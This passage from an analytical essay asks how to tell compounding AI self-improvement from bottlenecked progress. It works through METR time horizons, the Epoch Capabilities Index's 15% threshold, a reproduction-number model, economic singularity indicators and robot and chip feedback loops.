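| Robots at work | Time to record 100,000 years of activity |
|---|---|
| 20,000, about as many as AgiBot had made by September 2026 | 22 years |
| 500,000, about a year's output at the current limit on reducers | 10.5 months |
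| 10 million | 16 days |

Twenty thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record 40 million hours annually, nearly 80 times the rate that Generalist AI reported in late 2025. The real amount is probably much smaller, because many humanoids are in research laboratories or perform at events, and owners may not share their recordings.

The type of work also matters because robots learn more from new places and objects than from repetition. A fleet that spends a year moving the same boxes could add less useful training data than a few people who collect examples in many different homes. GlobalFoundries learns a lot about its equipment from its 90,000 inspections, but robots would probably learn little from them about using their hands.

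Boston Dynamics expects data from customers such as GlobalFoundries to be extremely useful for manufacturing within a few years. This is a supplier's prediction, not a measured gain. Better evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one with the fleet's recordings and one without, and comparing them at sites absent from both models' training data. Shipment figures can't show whether the recordings help, because they count robots regardless of what the robots do or record.

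Even if the data greatly improved robots, it might help language models much less. More useful robots would then contribute to AI research mainly through sales revenue, which companies could spend on chips.

### Generation times compared

The links differ enormously in how often they can run.

| Link | Approximate time for one trip around the loop | Trips in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 3 months to train a new leading model | 8 |
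| Robot data | 6 months to double Generalist AI's dataset at its 2025 pace, plus training | 3 or 4 |
| New chip technology | Many months | 1 or 2 |
| New chip factories | 19 to 38 months to build, plus time to reach full production | 0 or 1 |

As an invented example, suppose software efficiency rises by 20% in the first three-month generation, and the percentage gain in each later generation is a tenth smaller than the one before. Suppose also that robot-built factories triple the number of chips every 38 months.

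| Time from start | Gain from software | Gain from new chip factories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.9 times | None |
| 10 years | 6.5 times | 27 times |

A forecaster could ignore the factories for the first two years. After ten years, the factories would have contributed more than software, despite software's long head start. AI and robots may shorten construction times, which would let factories overtake software sooner, but the factory loop can't begin until robots can do most of the work.

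In one scenario Forethought describes, the software and chip-design loops are too weak to make progress accelerate, so AI at first improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Once robots can also expand chip production, growth speeds up over many years and eventually reaches doubling times of a few months or less. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. At one doubling every 22 months, that would take around 30 years, so the loop could continue long after the easier software gains run out.

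## How to tell compounding from bottlenecked progress

A laboratory's AI can improve faster every year because investors keep raising the budget, because engineers have just removed a slow step from their research, or because better AI is speeding up the search for still better AI. For a while, each of these could produce the same record, with successive doublings of efficiency taking 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. The records differ only later. Progress that depends on a growing budget slows down soon after the budget stops growing, and the gain from removing a slow step ends when another step becomes the bottleneck. If the feedback from better AI to AI research is strong, progress keeps speeding up without further outside help.

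### How long a record it takes

At r = 1.2, with β at 1, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval extends from 18% below the estimate to 23% above it, so the uncertainty in the average doubling time is larger than the 13% change from one doubling to the next.

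METR's estimate covers about eight doublings, which is a basis for roughly calculating how many are needed to detect a fall in the doubling time. An analyst could split a record in half and fit a separate trend to each half. A longer record makes both trends more certain because it contains more models and covers more growth. It also allows more time for the doubling time to fall.

| Doublings in the whole record | Fall in doubling time between the halves at r = 1.2 | Smallest fall the data could reliably show |
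|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 72% |
| 8 | 43% | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 44% |
| 12 | 56% | 36% |

An analyst would therefore need about ten doublings to distinguish r = 1.2 from steady exponential growth. If the first took 131 days, all ten would take just over two years. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and the analyst would need 12 or 13. These figures assume that doubling efficiency also doubles the horizon, and that the errors come from differences between models. Errors from the tasks wouldn't shrink as METR tested more models.

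Time horizons seem to have grown faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which is below the entire confidence interval for its estimate since 2023. But in those years laboratories also spent more and began training models to think before answering, which may have produced a one-time gain. We couldn't tell from doubling times alone what caused the faster growth, even if they were measured perfectly.

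### Subtracting the growth of inputs

One way to look for a cause is to subtract the progress that additional inputs can explain. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. They use a geometric average because the inputs multiply.

Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on staff, 50% on experimental compute and 10% on running AI researchers. In one year, staff grow 2.5-fold, experimental compute 3.3-fold and AI researchers tenfold. Research effort then grows by:

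2.5^0.4 × 3.3^0.5 × 10^0.1 ≈ 3.3 times

If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, r is about 0.92. An analyst who left out the AI researchers would find that effort grew only 2.9-fold and put r at 1.03. Omitting that 10% of the budget would change the forecast from fading to accelerating growth.

An estimate of r has to count all research effort, including AI labour. A test for feedback should subtract only the growth due to outside inputs, such as staff and chips bought with investors' money, because the analyst is looking for AI's own contribution. The remaining growth should rise as models improve if AI is compounding, but should be small if purchased inputs drive progress. Unmeasured inputs, such as better data, also end up in the remainder and can look like feedback.

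*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a statistical version of this test. It estimates the percentage increase in the rate of improvement for each 1% increase in capability, and repeats the estimate over a moving window. For example, if a capability measure goes from 100 to 110 and the yearly gain goes from 10 to 12, capability has risen by 10% and the rate of improvement by 20%. The ratio is 2, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. But if the number of chips also rose by 20% that year, the extra chips alone might explain the larger gain. The paper therefore also checks whether power, memory or other resources were limiting progress, and splits the data wherever the pattern changes.

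### Following a gain to the next stage

Passthrough, the share of a gain that reaches the next model, can show where a feedback loop weakens. If progress is compounding, passthrough should hold steady or rise as agents do more work. If there is a bottleneck, each further increase in coding or experiments should improve the finished model less, because work piles up in front of the slow step.

Delays can make a strong feedback loop look weak. Suppose coding output starts to grow by 20% a quarter, and all of this growth reaches new models two quarters later. Measured passthrough is zero for the first half-year. After that, models also improve by 20% a quarter, but their total gain, as a multiple of the starting level, stays about 31% below that of coding. An analyst should therefore compare growth rates rather than total gains, and allow for the time it takes to train a model.

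Low passthrough can also have a harmless cause. If agents make code easy to write, engineers may write many programs they expect to throw away. For example, they may try five versions of an experiment and keep one. The share of code that reaches a product then falls even though nobody is waiting for a reviewer. The length of the review queue would be better evidence of a bottleneck than the share of code that gets through.

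### Prices and spending shares

Another test is whether one input takes a growing share of spending, as a scarce input does when others can't replace it. The elasticity of substitution (σ) determines which input's share grows. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on computing and staff, and cheaper computing then raises the amount of computing per employee tenfold.

| σ between computing and staff | Computing's share of spending before | After |
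|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |

When σ is below 1, the laboratory buys far more computing but spends most of its money on staff, who are the bottleneck. Jones explains computers' falling share of income in the same way. Their prices fell faster than their quantity grew, while the scarce links in the economy earned high returns.

AI may be repeating this pattern. According to a preliminary estimate quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*, the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and its quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Yet revenue grew only moderately because prices per unit fell. If revenue had doubled, the quality-adjusted price would have fallen by more than 90%. The estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to better quality.

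By contrast, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding tools grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that agents can replace other inputs fairly easily. But a share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so the increase may partly reflect how little OpenAI had used these tools before.

Economists have applied similar tests to whole economies. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six signs of rapid growth through automation:

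- machines can easily replace workers;
- productivity growth is rising;
- owners of capital, such as machines and software, receive a rising share of income;
- the amount of capital is rising relative to output;
- computers and software make up a rising share of capital;
- more productivity growth is missing from official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises his result as showing that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away.

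Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of Nordhaus's signs every month, along with nine others. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because the prediction is ambiguous. The ratio might rise at first if companies accumulate machines before automation raises output much, but it would probably fall in a fully automated economy as each machine produced more and more.

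For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, simulates how much the indicator would normally vary around its 2010 level, and compares recent values with the simulations. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and a value above 95% counts as strong evidence.

| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
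| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of automation along supply chains |

Six of the twelve indicators fall in the top two categories, where chance alone would put two or three. But several of them measure almost the same thing, and the two indicators rated strong continue trends that began before modern AI. The lab compares current values with the 2010 level, so it counts a long, steady rise as evidence. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

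The supply-chain measures are the most relevant to the loop through robots and chips. They estimate how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain from raw materials to the final factory. A share of 100% would mean machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. For electronics, the share has been flat or has fallen slightly, so there is no sign that the physical loop is closing.

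Economic indicators will probably respond late to compounding AI progress. If weak links hold back the wider economy, as Jones argues, progress could compound inside laboratories for years while GDP growth looked normal. Interest rates could rise earlier, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, but government borrowing can also raise them.

### Gains that spread and constraints that move

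If drivers reinforce each other, a gain in one should lead to later gains in others. Suppose some robotics teams get a better coding model in January and others get it in June. If the model speeds up robotics, the January teams should improve first, after they have had a few months to use it. If both groups improve at the same time, the cause is more likely something they share, such as rising investment.

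Better language models have already passed this test in part, because they write better programs for robots. But a feedback loop also requires robots to improve chips or language models, and so far they have done little of that. The gains are therefore spreading to robotics without compounding through it. A forecaster who counted every field that AI speeds up could easily mistake the spread of a useful technology for a feedback loop.

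A more direct test is to relieve one constraint and see what else changes. The next table applies the earlier rule for research output, with σ at 0.5, to a laboratory with 400 units of research labour but only 100 units of experimental compute.

| Change | Research output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | |
| Twice the labour | 178 | 11% |
| Twice the compute | 267 | 67% |
| Twice as much of both | 320 | 100% |

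Compute is the bottleneck here. A laboratory could run this experiment on a few teams at a time, but the result would hold only while the mix of inputs stayed close to the current one. After several doublings of compute, labour would become the scarce input, and the same experiment would give the opposite result.

Relieving a constraint can also release progress that it had been holding back. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates what software makes possible from what a company has enough computing to run. In one illustration, the most advanced systems need 100 times as much computing as the first generally capable ones, and available computing grows by about 28% a year. If companies start with only twice the computing that the first systems need, they have to wait nearly 16 years to run the most advanced ones, even if the software is ready sooner. If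 a large new supply of chips suddenly ended that wait, capabilities would jump, though the feedback that improves the software might be no stronger than before.

### The 15% threshold

The most complete attempt to combine such evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for AI progress to accelerate by itself.

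The calculation combines the finding that the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles with the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With r at 1, doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort, so the 4.5 points gained from one doubling have to double research effort to provide enough for the next. That is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

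To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point, which is slower than the threshold of one doubling every 4.5 points.

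Neither number is precise. The threshold depends on r, and other estimates of efficiency growth would change the conclusion.

| Growth of efficiency per year | r | Gain per point needed | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

The 4.5-point figure is also uncertain. If some algorithms work well only in large training runs, better algorithms and more compute can't substitute for each other in the way the calculation assumes.

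The 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold figure comes from staff estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too optimistic, and it is for Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that scored 16 points more. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research effort and inputs multiply, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

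On the other hand, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If each of the first eight points added only 3%, each of the last eight must have added about 14% to reach a fourfold gain, which is almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing. Anthropic's later staff estimate of a twelvefold gain would meet the threshold if that gain had taken no more than about 16 points since early 2025, but the best internal model had probably improved by more than that by October 2026.

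The paper also suggests a way to estimate the gain from budgets. A 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson implies that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the gain in total research effort. For a 15% gain, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more copies. If a point is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No laboratory has published the share it spends on AI researchers, and the 2023 study predates modern agents.

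In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It's more useful for identifying missing data than for deciding whether AI has crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, measured at several scales, with the compute used for training;
- research spending on staff, experiments, AI researchers and data, with a price index that accounts for cheaper computing;
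- the number of researchers and engineers, by seniority;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and its results on real training problems;
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to research.

The trials would address the largest gap, which is that most existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, while the calibration requires the difference between using one model and using its successor. Each time a laboratory finishes a new model, it could measure this difference by giving the model to half of its teams a few weeks early. Better efficiency data would also remove much of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

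### The reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar condition by following a small improvement from one generation of AI to the next. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. Burtsev's version for AI is:

reproduction number = share of the gain that passes through × effect on research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a small gain in capability could make research 30% more productive, but only half of that benefit remains after testing and training, and the next gains are 10% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 30% ÷ 10%, or 1.5. A small extra gain leads to larger ones in later generations if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, roughly the same quantity is 9% ÷ 15%, or 0.6.

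In the basic model, adding staff or chips doesn't change the reproduction number, because they speed up the search for improvements but also use up the easy ones faster, and the two effects cancel. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or slowly with one above 1. Chips can still matter indirectly if they shorten development cycles or let more good ideas reach the next model.

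It may be hard to notice when the reproduction number rises above 1, because an extra gain can't multiply faster than the development cycle allows, no matter how fast the research is. If six months pass before an improvement helps build the next system, the extra gain needs at least 10 months to double at a reproduction number of 1.5. At 1.1, it needs at least 3.6 years, and changes in spending could hide the growth over that time.

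Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. In each simulation, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods, but a larger share of each gain feeds back into further progress as AI improves. The thresholds are "AGI", meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and "ASI", meaning much higher performance on the same tasks. The reproduction numbers in the table follow from Burtsev's equations.

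| Feedback | Reproduction number at the start | At its peak | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the moderate case, the number exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back well before AGI, yet AI reaches AGI in about half the time. With weak feedback, the number never comes close to 1, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier. A number below 1 would therefore rule out self-amplification but not a large speed-up. Burtsev chose the strength of feedback and the other main values to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates aren't forecasts.

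Measuring a single laboratory may miss feedback between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results or tools. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. The transfer of ideas between laboratories is therefore worth measuring too, although secrecy and staff movement make it hard to observe.

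### What the newest capability trends show

The trend in Epoch AI's index is the easiest to read. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 (150 points, August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167 points, September 2026), the pace was about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once and has since stayed close to the new trend.

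Growth in inputs is enough to explain that pace. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. At 4.5 points per doubling, the index should rise 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has. This leaves no unexplained acceleration, but the efficiency figure could include some feedback if AI helped find the new algorithms. Data on training compute since 2024 are also scarce.

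A large acceleration would be easy to see on the index. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely growth in effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 8%. If growth did triple and the index's relationship with compute held, the index would rise by about 45 points a year.

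METR's time horizons can't show whether progress in 2026 is compounding or bottlenecked. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. By early September, a doubling time of 131 days would have raised the best horizon to about 36 hours, and a doubling time of 89 days to about 62. Both are well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so METR can't distinguish them with its current tasks. Its figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is compatible with either steady or accelerating growth.

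Changes to the measurement can also distort the trend. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about 29 days of progress. An analyst who combined uncorrected scores for old models with corrected scores for new ones could see a slowdown that never happened.

Benchmarks with a maximum score can distort trends. If a model's ability rises steadily, its score on a typical test might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and then 95%. The gains grow at first, as if progress were accelerating, and then shrink, as if it had hit a bottleneck. Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark, but it still needs new tests that the best models can't yet pass.

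The clearest rise above the earlier trend is in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This is good evidence of faster progress in cybersecurity, but the acceleration could be narrow, because cyber tasks are easy to check automatically and so suit training and repeated attempts by agents. Similar results on work that needs expert judgement would make a broader acceleration more likely.

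### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic uses a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold in its safety planning. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to that threshold. But if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold across METR's interval. The data therefore don't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, although the company judged in November that it had.

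Whether a speedup is sustained matters more than the exact factor. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the pace once takes 3.2 times the research effort. Keeping it doubled takes much more, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

| Growth of efficiency | Research effort needed to keep up the pace |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | Must grow 2.5-fold a year |
| 9-fold a year (twice as many doublings) | Must grow 6.2-fold a year |

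If Anthropic's pace stays doubled for several years while staff and chips grow no faster than before, AI must be supplying rapidly increasing amounts of research effort. That would be strong evidence of feedback, though progress would not be accelerating. If the pace falls back, the doubling more likely came from removing a few slow steps. If the pace doubles again, compounding becomes much harder to dispute.

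A company's own scores can accelerate while the frontier advances at its usual pace, so Anthropic's result can be consistent with the steady trend for the whole industry. If all the leading companies had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, Epoch AI's index should have risen at about 27 points a year, but it rose at about 16. Anthropic may have been catching up with the best models elsewhere, or it may have improved most on the kinds of benchmark METR used. A speed-up late in the period would also affect the index less.

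### Which observations favour which regime

| Observation | What it favours | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up while staff and purchased chips grow steadily | Compounding | Not visible in Epoch AI's index, where growth in inputs can explain the trend |
| Each point on the index adds at least 15% to research productivity | Compounding | About 9% on average since early 2025, possibly rising |
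| Extra code and experiments add less and less to new models | Bottleneck | Gains in coding at Anthropic far exceed gains in its models, but delays explain part of the gap |
| An input becomes cheap and its share of spending falls | Bottleneck elsewhere | True of computers in the US economy; OpenAI's use of coding agents shows the opposite |
| Gains in models lead to better robots or chips, which then improve models | Compounding | Models help robots, with little sign of the return path |
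| Doubling one input helps much more than doubling another | Bottleneck in the more helpful input | No published trial at a leading laboratory |
| Progress doubles its pace and then returns to the old one | One-time gain | Too early to tell at Anthropic |
| Progress doubles its pace again without faster growth in outside inputs | Compounding | Not observed |
| Scores approach the limit of a test | Neither | METR's time horizons above 16 hours |
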